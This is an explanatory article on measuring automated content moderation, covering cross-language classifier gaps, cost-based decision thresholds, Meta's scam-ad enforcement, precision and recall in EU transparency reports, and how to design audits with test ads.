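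Supporting a language may mean only that a system accepts text in it and returns a verdict. WildGuard returned verdicts on Arabic prompts, but its F1 score was 17 out of 100. English must have been among Meta's 80 or so supported languages, yet Facebook eventually approved all the English hate speech ads in the Kenyan test.

A system can catch violations equally often in two languages and still perform worse in one of them. Suppose it catches 90 of 100 violating ads in both English and Tamil, but blocks two of 100 honest ads in English and 40 of 100 in Tamil. Its recall is equal, but Tamil-speaking shopkeepers would not consider it fair. A comparison therefore needs both the miss rate and the false-positive rate, measured at the thresholds the platform uses. It should also include ads that native speakers wrote in their usual dialect and spelling, because translations of English examples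 may leave out the wording that causes the most errors.

Meta's claim of broader coverage is plausible. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) tested how often 13 recent language models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests in ten languages. Older models were much less safe in languages such as Bengali and Swahili, but this gap had largely closed for the leading models and was close to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Refusing a harmful request requires a model to understand the text, as judging an ad against a policy does, though the two tasks differ.

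Meta's announcement gives no accuracy figures for any language. Tech Policy Press has published a proposal for platforms to measure the gap between languages before and after they invest in closing it. Meta already has some of the data needed for this, since Facebook and Instagram are among the few platforms that report accuracy by language under EU rules, according to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026). Those reports don't cover languages such as Amharic, Burmese and Swahili, in which Facebook approved every hate speech ad that Global Witness submitted.

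## Why might a system pass content it already suspects?

A platform can run an ad that its own classifier rated as a probable violation. The mango-flavoured e-cigarette ad scored 0.65, but the platform had set the threshold for human review at 0.70.

### What a 95% threshold implies

Suppose a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, so that 65% of the ads scoring 0.65 really do break the rule. Let p be the probability that an ad breaks the rule, C_FP the cost of a wrongful removal and C_FN the cost of a miss. Blocking the ad is a mistake only if the ad follows the policy, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) × C_FP. The expected cost of running it is p × C_FN. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

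p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule for decisions of any kind. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. A threshold of 0.95 means that C_FP is 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 times C_FN, so a platform that uses it treats a wrongful removal as 19 times as bad as a miss.

If 1,000 ads all score 0.90, about 900 break the rules and 100 don't. A platform that counts one wrongful removal as heavily as 19 misses will still run them all, because running them causes about 900 misses, while blocking them causes about 100 wrongful removals, which count as much as 1,900 misses.

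Suppose the platform can also send an ad to a human reviewer who is always right, and each review costs R. The platform should run the ad without review if p × C_FN is less than R, and block it without review if (1 − p) × C_FP is less than R. The mango example's thresholds of 0.70 and 0.95 then imply that R equals both 0.70 × C_FN and 0.05 × C_FP, so a wrongful removal costs 14 times as much as a miss.

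A review threshold of 0.70 implies that checking an ad is 70% as bad as missing a violation, which would be unreasonable for a death threat. A platform is more likely to set the threshold that high because it has too few reviewers, a common constraint according to *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026). If 30,000 ads a day score above 0.50 and the staff can check only 10,000, the platform has to raise the threshold or let the queue grow.

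The right threshold also depends on how harmful the violation is. Elkan points out that a bank may reasonably refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost so much. By the same reasoning, a platform could block suspected calls for murder at a score of 0.20 and exaggerated claims about shampoo only at 0.95.

The formula can mislead if the scores aren't accurate probabilities. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) found that the thresholds with the lowest weighted error in practice were consistently higher than the formula's. Once a false alarm counted more than 30 times as much as a miss, the best threshold was 1, so the classifier was no longer useful for telling vandalism from honest edits.

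### One threshold in several languages

A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match how often violations occur, so that 95% of the ads scoring 0.95 are violations. It may be well calibrated in one language and poorly calibrated in another. Here is an invented example of a platform that blocks ads at 0.95 in three languages:

| Language | Ads scoring 0.95 that really break the rule | One wrongful removal counts as much as |
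|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 19 misses |
| B | 99% | 99 misses |
| C | 75% | 3 misses |

The platform has chosen a single threshold, but it is far more reluctant to block ads in language B than in language C.

German seems to have been like language C for Google's Perspective. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) scored 10,000 German tweets about Covid vaccines and their English translations. At a threshold of 0.7, a platform would have removed ten times more of the German tweets than of the translations. Italian tweets scored about the same before and after translation into English, so machine translation softening the insults probably doesn't explain the gap. Even Wikipedia summaries scored higher in German. Yet Tonneau and colleagues found that Perspective ranked hateful German tweets far better than chance, so a classifier can rank posts usefully even when its scores are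 too high.

A system can classify content correctly but disregard the result because its confidence is below a set threshold. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how three commercial AI services sorted voice assistant requests by purpose in 51 languages. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna correctly classified a question about the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30 respectively. A threshold of 0.9 would have excluded the Swahili and Javanese answers.

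Even among requests that a service classified correctly in both languages, the English version cleared the threshold 9 to 12 percentage points more often on average. If ad classifiers behave similarly, a platform could correctly identify a threat in Swahili and still run the ad. Translating the requests into English first nearly eliminated the difference at this threshold.

When a model is less accurate, its confidence may fall, but not by enough. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on tasks that included content safety. Outside English, confidence fell only about half as much as accuracy. A confidence threshold that kept errors to 5% of accepted answers in English allowed 10% in Tamil. The mismatch was largest on safety tasks in Swahili, where accuracy fell by 11.6 points more than confidence. Some of those errors may be harmful messages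 that a model confidently labels safe, and a platform would not catch them by slightly lowering its blocking threshold.

Setting a separate threshold for each language helps, but it can require many more reviewers. In *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, Vangala and Vangala (2026) trained a classifier to sort news by topic in 16 African languages. With one shared threshold, its automatic labels for Somali articles were right 79.5% of the time. A separate threshold for Somali raised this to 94.4%, but the share of articles that needed a human reviewer rose from 9.5% to 43%. One or two hundred labelled examples per language were enough to set the thresholds, so for a large platform the main expense would be the extra reviewers.

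### Suspected scammers who kept advertising

According to internal documents that Reuters reported on in November 2025, Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain the advertiser was committing fraud (The Pulitzer Prizes, *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*).

Meta let likely scammers keep advertising if it was less than 95% certain of fraud, but charged them more to win its ad auctions. This "penalty bid" was meant to reduce the number of people who saw their ads. Meta would sell fewer scam ads but earn more from each one.

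The 95% figure applied to banning advertisers, so we can't tell from it what score would lead Meta to reject a single ad. A ban can do far more damage to an honest business than one rejected ad, so it makes sense to require more certainty before a ban. But uncertainty is a poor explanation for how Meta treated repeat offenders. A small advertiser could be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, and some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes.

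Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about $16 billion, or 10% of its 2024 revenue. It was earning about $7 billion a year from scam ads that showed clear signs of fraud. In early 2025, Meta barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million over six months. That limit included revenue lost from honest ads blocked by mistake.

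Lost revenue complicates the formula, which assumes that a correct removal costs nothing. Suppose a suspicious ad would earn a platform $100, and running a scam would cost it $60 in fines and lost trust. Blocking the ad loses $100 whether or not it is a scam, so a platform that counted only its own money would run the ad even at a score of 1. Now suppose it also counts the $800 that a scam's victims would lose and the $100 of profit that a wrongful block would cost an honest shop. It would then block any ad that scored above about 0.21:

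100 + 100 × (1 − p) < 860 × p, so p > 200 ÷ 960

In a November 2024 document, Meta put its revenue from scam ads with "higher legal risk" at $3.5 billion every six months and concluded that this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement.

Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the documents gave "a selective view". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give an updated figure. He said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Stone also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months, and that tests of the penalty bids had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. If so, the penalty bids did not raise Meta's total revenue, though they still let suspected scammers advertise.

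In December, Reuters reported that some ads placed through large Chinese agencies could keep running after Meta's software had flagged them. Meta left them up until a person had reviewed them, which could take days or never happen. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut scams and other banned ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Meta had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners in 18 months.

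Rob Leathern, a former Meta executive, suggested judging the agencies by their overall record. He told Lazarus (2025), in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*, that a platform can drop the partners whose violation rates stay too high. The platform would not need to be nearly certain about any single ad.

A lower threshold would not have stopped every scam. When Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples, Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its written policy. The rest violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", so a classifier that followed the policy perfectly would have passed them.

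### Meta decides to require more confidence

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's filters would need "much higher confidence" before taking down content. The filters would focus on illegal and severe violations, and Meta would wait for someone to report lesser ones. According to the transcript published by Tech Policy Press, Zuckerberg said the existing filters took down a lot of content by mistake.

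Zuckerberg called the change a trade-off in which Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but also take down fewer innocent people's posts and accounts. Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid* described this as an admission that Meta's AI could not handle nuanced moderation at such a large scale.

Meta removed 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Meta said it had halved its mistakes. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) later put the reduction in mistakes in the US at more than 75%.

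Social Media Today pointed out that a platform that removes less will make fewer wrongful removals. Removals of hateful content fell by 54%, so wrongful ones would also have fallen by 54% even if Meta's decisions were no more accurate than before. Meta had also relaxed its hate speech rules in January, so some of the posts it now left up no longer broke them.

Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that violent content, bullying and harassment increased on Facebook in early 2025. Meta attributed a further rise in violent and graphic content that spring to "changes we made to reduce mistakes", and took steps to limit it. This is unusually direct evidence of the trade-off because Meta itself identified the cause. Violent content became less common again at the end of the year, after Meta adjusted its detection technology.

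There is good reason to be cautious about removals, because a wrongful one can silence someone who has broken no rule or close a shop's account in its busiest week. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) implies that about 9% of removals on Facebook are wrong. EFF, a digital-rights group, strongly condemned Meta's decision to allow more anti-LGBTQ+ speech, but argued that sincere reforms could protect both free expression and marginalised users.

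The argument against very high thresholds is that other people bear the losses when harmful content gets through. Meta's safety staff estimated in 2025 that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the US. Someone whose post Meta removes can often get it restored on appeal, but a scam victim can't recover their savings by appealing to Meta. A platform will set its threshold too high if it ignores those losses, and too low if it ignores honest advertisers.

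### A rule that users cannot read

After the Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, Meta lowered the confidence it required before acting on offensive content in the region from 80% to 40%, and then to 25% for Palestinians, according to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. If the scores were accurate, Meta treated a wrongful removal as four times as bad as a miss at the 80% threshold, but only a third as bad at 25%.

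Meta said it set a lower threshold for comments from Palestinians because more of them broke its rules. That could be a valid reason, because scores that were accurate when violations were rare will be too low once violations become common. Elkan shows how to correct for this. A score of 0.40 means odds of 2 to 3, and 0.25 means 1 to 3. If the odds of a violation were twice as high among Palestinian comments as elsewhere in the region, and nothing else differed, a score of 0.25 there would mean the same as 0.40 elsewhere. Checking this would require the violation rates in each place.

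The Oversight Board found that Meta had not restored the old thresholds by 11 December 2023. That month Human Rights Watch (2023) published a review of 1,050 cases of online censorship and accused Meta of suppressing support for Palestinians. The group said its cases were not necessarily representative, and readers cannot tell from them how many removals the lower thresholds caused.

A threshold is in effect part of the policy because it helps determine which content stays up. Two platforms could publish the same ban on nicotine ads, but if one blocks ads that the classifier scores at 0.50 or higher and the other blocks only those at 0.95 or higher, the second will allow many ads that the first would reject, and people who read the written policy can't tell.

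No platform can catch everything. In a lawsuit over scam ads, Meta argued that its terms of service do not promise "the impossible task" of keeping users from ever seeing misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). But a platform could say how many wrongful removals it will accept to prevent a given number of misses. Publishing exact thresholds might help scammers, though a threshold is much less useful to them if they can't see their ads' scores.

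Without classifier scores, audits that submit test advertisements often can't show whether the system suspected an ad it approved. YouTube's "limited" approvals in South Africa suggest that its system had detected a problem, but an ordinary approval looks the same whether the ad scored 0.05 or 0.94. The platform would need a better classifier to catch the ad that scored 0.05, but it could have stopped the one that scored 0.94 by lowering its threshold.

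## What do platforms' published accuracy figures measure?

At the end of June 2026, Meta put its enforcement precision, the share of its removals that were correct, at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram, and that about one removal in ten was wrong. Both figures can be true because Meta removed less than 1% of everything people posted, and a tenth of 1% is 0.1%. The one-in-ten figure matters to someone whose post has been removed, while the 0.1% is closer to the risk for a typical post.

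Even a tiny share of all content can be a lot of posts. People produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content that quarter, and 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million. Meta said the share was "less than" 0.1%, so the true number may be much lower.

### Equal precision, unequal recall

Neither figure counts misses. Suppose people publish 1,000,000 posts, of which 2,000 break the rules. One platform removes 1,000 posts and another removes 200, both with 91% precision:

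| | Removes 1,000 posts | Removes 200 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct removals | 910 | 182 |
| Wrongful removals | 90 | 18 |
| Misses | 1,090 | 1,818 |
| Precision | 91% | 91% |
| Share of all posts wrongly removed | 0.009% | 0.0018% |
| Recall | 45.5% | 9.1% |
| Accuracy | 99.88% | 99.82% |

The platform that removes 200 posts leaves up nine-tenths of the violations, yet it has the same precision as the other platform and nearly the same accuracy. It also wrongly removes only a fifth as many posts.

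Something similar may have happened on Instagram. According to *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, a report from Denmark's ministry of higher education, the organisation Digitalt Ansvar found that Meta cut the amount of content it moderated on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025. Instagram's global precision was above 87% in the third quarter of that year and about 92% by mid-2026. Precision should rise when a platform requires more confidence before removing posts, as Meta had begun to do. Recall probably fell, but it is unclear by how much, partly because Meta had also relaxed some of its rules.

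Outsiders sometimes use appeals to estimate an error rate. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in a quarter, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Davy concludes in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that at least some of the extra removals were wrong, but warns against calculating precision from appeals, because not everyone appeals and some groups do so more readily than others. Appeals against removals also can't reveal violating content that the platform left up.

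In 2019, an expert group commissioned by Facebook urged the company to publish both precision and recall. Meta released its first global precision figures in December 2025.

### Prevalence depends on who labels the sample

Prevalence comes closer to measuring misses, because it includes violating content that the platform failed to stop before people saw it. Platforms estimate prevalence by having reviewers label a sample of views.

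The estimate therefore depends on how accurate those labels are:

measured prevalence = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Here p is the true prevalence, s is the share of violating views that the reviewers recognise, and f is the share of innocent views that they wrongly mark as violating. If p is 0.10% and reviewers recognise 65% of violations with no false alarms, the platform will measure 0.065%. If it trains them to recognise every violation, it will measure 0.10%, although users are seeing the same content as before.

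In late 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta said that prevalence had only "appeared to increase", because better reviewer training and new review workflows had changed how reviewers labelled the samples.

If the training made the reviewers more accurate, Meta's earlier figures had understated prevalence by about a third. But the training could also have made them too strict. If true prevalence were 0.065% and reviewers wrongly marked 4 in every 10,000 views of content that broke no rules, the estimate would still fall in the new range. Because violations are so rare, a very small rate of false alarms can distort the estimate as much as missing a large share of violations.

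Changes to a platform's rules also change the prevalence figure. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* reports that YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025, which slightly raised its "Violative View Rate", the site's name for prevalence. A platform can also lower its prevalence by relaxing a rule, without removing any posts.

Sometimes people really do see more violating content. Violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% of views in late 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, an increase that Meta attributed to world events.

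### One model that enforces the rules and checks the result

Over the same period, nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits large language models, which it deployed "to close enforcement gaps". That is plausible, since nudity tends to be easier than hate speech for both people and software to judge. But the fall is about as large as the rise on Instagram that Meta attributed to reviewer training, so a change in labelling alone could produce a shift this large.

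Meta announced in March 2026 that it was also using AI to help measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. It didn't specify in its summary of the later results whether AI labelled the samples. AI is useful for this because a model can label far more views than people can, and the platform can keep the same version from one quarter to the next.

The danger is that the measuring model may miss the same things as the model that enforces the rules. Suppose that of every 1,000,000 views, 600 are of plain nudity and 400 are of a disguised kind that the model can't recognise. People who label the sample carefully will find a prevalence of 0.10%. The platform then deploys the model, which removes half of the plain nudity:

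| | Plain | Disguised | True prevalence | Prevalence measured by the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 600 | 400 | 0.10% | 0.06% |
| After the model removes half of the plain kind | 300 | 400 | 0.07% | 0.03% |
| After the disguised kind doubles | 300 | 800 | 0.11% | 0.03% |

By the last row, users see more violating content than at the start, but the platform would report half as much. If people had labelled the first sample and the model had labelled the last, it would report less than a third as much.

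Checking a classifier with a different model helps only if the two make different mistakes. Models that learned from similar text and the same reviewers' labels may both miss a new code word. People can find these misses if they check some of the content the classifier passed as well as the content it flagged. When a platform changes its labelling method, it could label one quarter's sample both ways, so that readers can see how much of the change in the accuracy figure comes from the method.

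### What EU law asks for

Most of these figures are voluntary, but the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months and break the indicators down by each of the EU's 24 official languages.

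*Operationalizing Content Moderation "Accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* points out that the law doesn't specify which content to test on or what counts as the right answer. The usual definition of accuracy also works poorly when violations are rare, as the example of the two imaginary platforms shows. The paper argues that the law's purpose justifies interpreting "accuracy" as precision and recall.

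*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced common templates for reporting accuracy, precision and recall, with separate rows for each moderation system. Platforms must also describe how they calculated the figures and give a measure of exposure, such as the percentage of views that went to violating content. Where applicable, they must estimate how many views such content gets before they act on it. Reporting the accuracy of their human reviewers is optional.

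The largest platforms began collecting data for the templates in July 2025. They published the first reports in February 2026 (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026), and many published a second set in August.

### Why removed posts cannot show recall

The instructions ask for accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content". This works for precision, since the platform can take a sample of removed posts and have people check how many broke the rules. It doesn't work for recall. Every post in the sample is a correct removal or a wrongful one, so the sample contains no misses:

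recall = correct removals ÷ (correct removals + 0) = 100%

Accuracy in a sample of removed posts is the same as precision. To measure recall, the platform also has to look for violations among the posts it left up.

A platform might instead count as misses only the violations that its human reviewers later found. In the earlier example, the software correctly removed 910 of 2,000 violating posts. If reviewers found another 60, the platform could report a recall of 910 ÷ 970, or 93.8%, when the true figure was 45.5%. If it then cut its review team and reviewers found only 30, the reported recall would rise to 96.8%, although the software had not improved.

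TikTok appears to have used a calculation of this kind. It reported a recall of 0.938 and a precision of 0.976 for the second half of 2025. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, and that TikTok later confirmed 97.6% of those decisions. TikTok can only have counted violating content that it knew about, so the 93.8% is probably the automated share of its enforcement.

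*TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that TikTok put the automated share of its removals at 94.1% for the first half of 2026. TikTok also had 41% fewer human moderators for the EU than in October 2024. Either better software or fewer people to find what the software missed would raise the automated share.

### What the platforms reported

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, a May 2026 study, collected the first set of figures from the eight largest social media platforms in the EU. The last column of the table is calculated from the other three figures.

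| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Share of tested items that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | Roughly 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
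| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | About 59% |

The calculation works because accuracy depends on how common violations are among the tested items. Take TikTok. For each violating item, its recall implies 0.062 misses:

1 − 0.938 = 0.062

Its precision implies another 0.023 wrongful removals:

0.938 × (1 − 0.976) ÷ 0.976 = 0.023

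That makes 0.085 errors per violating item. An accuracy of 91.8% means 0.082 errors per item, violating or not, so about 96% of all items (0.082 ÷ 0.085) are violating.

If TikTok's three figures describe the same set of items, it must have tested its systems almost entirely on content that somebody had already identified as violating, because far fewer than 96% of ordinary posts break the rules. X and Pinterest seem to have done something similar to a lesser degree. Snapchat's figures can't all describe one set of items, because its precision and recall would give an accuracy of at least 89%. Snapchat may have averaged the results of several systems or used a different sample for each figure.

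Facebook and Instagram have two of the lowest recalls in the table, but their figures are among the few consistent with testing on ordinary content. Ranking the platforms by recall could therefore favor those that searched least thoroughly for violations they missed. Facebook's automated systems missed 48% of violations, yet their accuracy still rounds to 100%.

Facebook's 96% figure for the EU is higher than the global precision of just over 90% that Meta published for part of the same period. Both figures could be correct, because the EU one covers automated decisions and the global one covers all removals.

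YouTube's two recall figures are the hardest to explain. Taken literally, they mean that its software caught about 3 of every 2,000 violating posts and videos but missed only 4 of every 10,000 violating ads. YouTube may have counted only fully automated removals for users' content, or defined a miss differently for ads. The near-perfect figure for ads is weak evidence that YouTube would now stop hateful ads like those it approved in South Africa in 2023. More than half of the tested ads apparently broke the rules, so YouTube probably didn't draw them at random from everything advertisers submitted. A hateful ad it had approved would count as a miss only if someone later found it and added it to the test.

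### Languages and countries

Only four of the eight platforms broke their figures down by language. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, LinkedIn 22 and X seven. However, the study elsewhere describes LinkedIn's figures as broken down by country, so it is unclear which breakdown LinkedIn used. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of content.

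Accuracy figures by country are a poor substitute for figures by language. Irish is an official EU language, but people in Ireland post mostly in English, so TikTok's figure for Ireland would barely change even if its systems missed every violation in Irish.

Even a proper breakdown by language omits some content, because the European Commission tells platforms to leave out items whose only violation is in the images. The figures for Hungarian, for instance, would exclude a video that broke the rules only through its pictures.

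### Reports that contradict the public database

The records that platforms filed in the EU's public database for July to December 2025 should roughly match the totals in their reports for those months. For some platforms they do, but for others the study found enormous gaps. These are the numbers of actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms:

| Platform | In the database | In the platform's report |
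|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| YouTube, ads | 49.0 million | 48.3 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

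Snapchat's figures for actions that followed reports of illegal content had the opposite error, with nearly 1.8 million in the database and 2,961 in its report. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) replaced the original report on 1 April, five weeks after the original was published. EU rules allow such corrections if the platform explains them.

The sources also disagree about automation. Facebook and Instagram reported using fully automated moderation extensively, but marked none of their database records as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its records as involving no automation, even though it claimed to have handled almost every item on the day it was posted. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) found an earlier instance of this problem when it examined 1.58 billion records from 2024, in which X had reported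 no delay for any of its decisions.

The study can't establish which source is right, or whether the platforms made mistakes or just counted differently. But precision and recall for automated decisions depend on knowing which decisions were automated. If Facebook classified a removal as automated in one source and partly human in the other, a reader can't be sure which removals its 96% precision covers.

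## How can enforcement fidelity be measured?

To measure enforcement fidelity, an auditor compares the platform's decision on each piece of content with the decision informed readers reach by carefully applying the written policy. Outsiders can write test items, have experts judge them, and then submit them to the platform. A platform's staff can also sample real content that their systems passed.

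Most audits using test ads have so far included no more than a few dozen violating ads and almost no permitted ones. A sounder audit would need more ads, including ones that follow the rules, and labels from people who didn't help write them.

### Writing the test items

The auditor starts by breaking the policy into clauses. Meta's nicotine rule has at least three, covering the sale of nicotine products, their use, and the exception for approved products that help people quit. For each clause, the auditor writes ads that break it and permitted look-alikes, which share words or images with the violating ads but follow the rule:

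| Clause | Violating ad | Permitted look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| No promoting the sale of nicotine | "Mango e-cigarettes, now $8" | "Mango iced tea, now $8" |
| No promoting its use | "Nothing beats a vape after work" | "Worried about your teenager's vaping? Call our nurse" |
| Exception for approved quitting aids | "Quit smoking with our new mango vape" | "Quit smoking with FDA-approved patches" |

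The violating ads measure misses, and the look-alikes measure wrongful rejections.

In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent more than 107,000 comments to AutoMod, a tool that streamers on Twitch use to filter their chat. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught only 22% of the hateful comments. It also blocked 98.5% of a separate set of messages that used sensitive words in an educational or empowering way, even though Twitch's guidelines allow such use.

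Some audits submit only permitted ads. During the 2018 US midterm campaign, Facebook and Google required political advertisers to verify their identity. For *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems*, Matias, Hounsel and Feamster (2021) wrote software that generated ads for albums by musicians who shared a candidate's surname, for national parks and for Veterans Day parades. Seven testers submitted 477 of these ads. Google blocked none of its 239, and Facebook blocked 10 of its 238 as political. Nine of those ten were for parks or parades, so Facebook's review seems to have misclassified ads about civic subjects more often than ads with candidates' names.

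The park ads urged people to visit "before it's destroyed by climate change", which some readers might consider political. Facebook reversed its decision on both ads the researchers appealed, which supports their reading of the rule. Independent labels collected beforehand would have been stronger evidence.

Native speakers should produce the matching versions in each language. For *SEAHateCheck*, native speakers from Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam translated sentence templates, which the researchers used to generate 31,172 test cases. They labelled 10,926 of these, noting whether each sounded natural and whether a reader would need more context. An auditor could use the same two questions to remove ads that a platform might pass only because the translation was clumsy. The set should also include some ads that native speakers wrote from scratch.

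At least three experts should then independently label every ad using the published policy, without knowing which ads the auditor meant as violations or what the platform decided. If they disagree about an ad, the auditor should report it separately and leave it out of the main result.

### Submitting them

A platform that catches one violating ad may distrust the account and reject everything else from it. If an auditor submits all the English ads from an account before the Irish ones, a difference in results between the languages could be due to the account's reputation. The auditor can avoid this by using several accounts of similar age, location and payment method, and by submitting a random mix of violating and permitted ads from each.

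Shukla and colleagues tested whether message order affected the decisions of AutoMod, Twitch's automated moderation tool. They sent 100 hateful messages, and AutoMod blocked 35. It blocked the same 35 when they mixed in 100 harmless messages, and reordering the messages never changed a decision. AutoMod apparently judged each message on its own. Ad review also considers an account's history, so an auditor can't assume that it judges each ad independently.

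For each ad, the auditor records the decision, the stated reason and the time. In the 2018 audit, Facebook rejected one album ad because the cover showed too much skin, so Matias and colleagues did not count the rejection as a mistake about politics. Facebook approved the ad after they changed the picture. Recording the times lets the auditor compare results from before and after if a platform updates its system during the test.

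Sometimes a system has more outcomes than the auditor expects. On Twitch, some messages neither appeared in the chat nor reached AutoMod. Most contained slurs, so the researchers suspect that an earlier filter removed them.

The auditor should also submit identical copies of some ads from different accounts, because one decision may not be typical. Meta, for example, labelled near-identical Hungarian videos inconsistently. The auditor can then change one feature at a time to help explain a decision. Shukla and colleagues took 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had passed and replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur. AutoMod then blocked every one, which suggests that it had passed the originals because they contained no slur.

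Matias and colleagues published their analysis plan before collecting any data. This prevents researchers from trying many comparisons and reporting only the most striking one.

### How much do 40 approvals prove?

TikTok approved all 16 of the election ads in the Irish test of June 2024. Suppose these were a random sample of similar ads. The exact 95% interval for the pass rate starts at the rate L at which 16 approvals in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time:

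L¹⁶ = 0.025, so L = 0.025^(1/16) = 0.79

The result is therefore consistent with any pass rate from 79% to 100%. For 40 approvals out of 40, as on Facebook and TikTok in South Africa in December 2023, the same calculation gives a lower limit of 91%.

However, that calculation assumes 40 independent ads. If the auditor made them from 10 texts, each in four languages, a system that misses the English version of a text may well miss the Zulu version for the same reason. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) discusses this problem in tests of language models, where one question may appear in many languages. If the versions of a text always get the same result, each text counts as one observation. The auditor then has 10 approvals out of 10, and the interval starts at 69%.

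The truth usually lies between these extremes. A formula by the statistician Leslie Kish, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language-model tests, estimates how much information the repetition costs:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of versions of each text, and ρ is the correlation between their results, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With four versions and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 2.5. The 40 ads then carry as much information as 40 ÷ 2.5 = 16 independent ones, so the lower limit is again 79%.

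An auditor can't estimate ρ when every ad passes, because the results don't vary. Reporting both limits, 69% and 91%, would be more honest. Standard corrections for this kind of clustering also work poorly with few texts. According to *GYROval*, they need about 50 clusters, and with 11 to 20, tests designed to have a 5% false alarm rate have a rate of 8% to 12%.

Forty different texts give a better estimate of the overall pass rate than 10 texts that each appear in four languages. Matched versions are still the best way to compare languages, because each text serves as its own control.

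Comparing pass rates requires larger samples than most audits have had. An auditor would need about 80 independent ads in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between pass rates of 40% and 20%. Matias and colleagues simulated thousands of possible audits before choosing their sample size. They aimed for about 240 ads in each main comparison, enough to detect differences of around five percentage points.

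A measured error rate of zero also has a confidence interval. Google blocked none of the 239 permitted ads, but its true rate of wrongly blocking such ads could have been as high as 1.5%.

These intervals apply only to ads like the ones tested, however many the auditor submits.

### Estimating misses from inside a platform

A platform can estimate how many violations it missed by reviewing a sample of the content it passed. In the earlier example, the platform removed 1,000 of 1,000,000 posts, 910 of them correctly, but nobody knows how many violations remain among the other 999,000.

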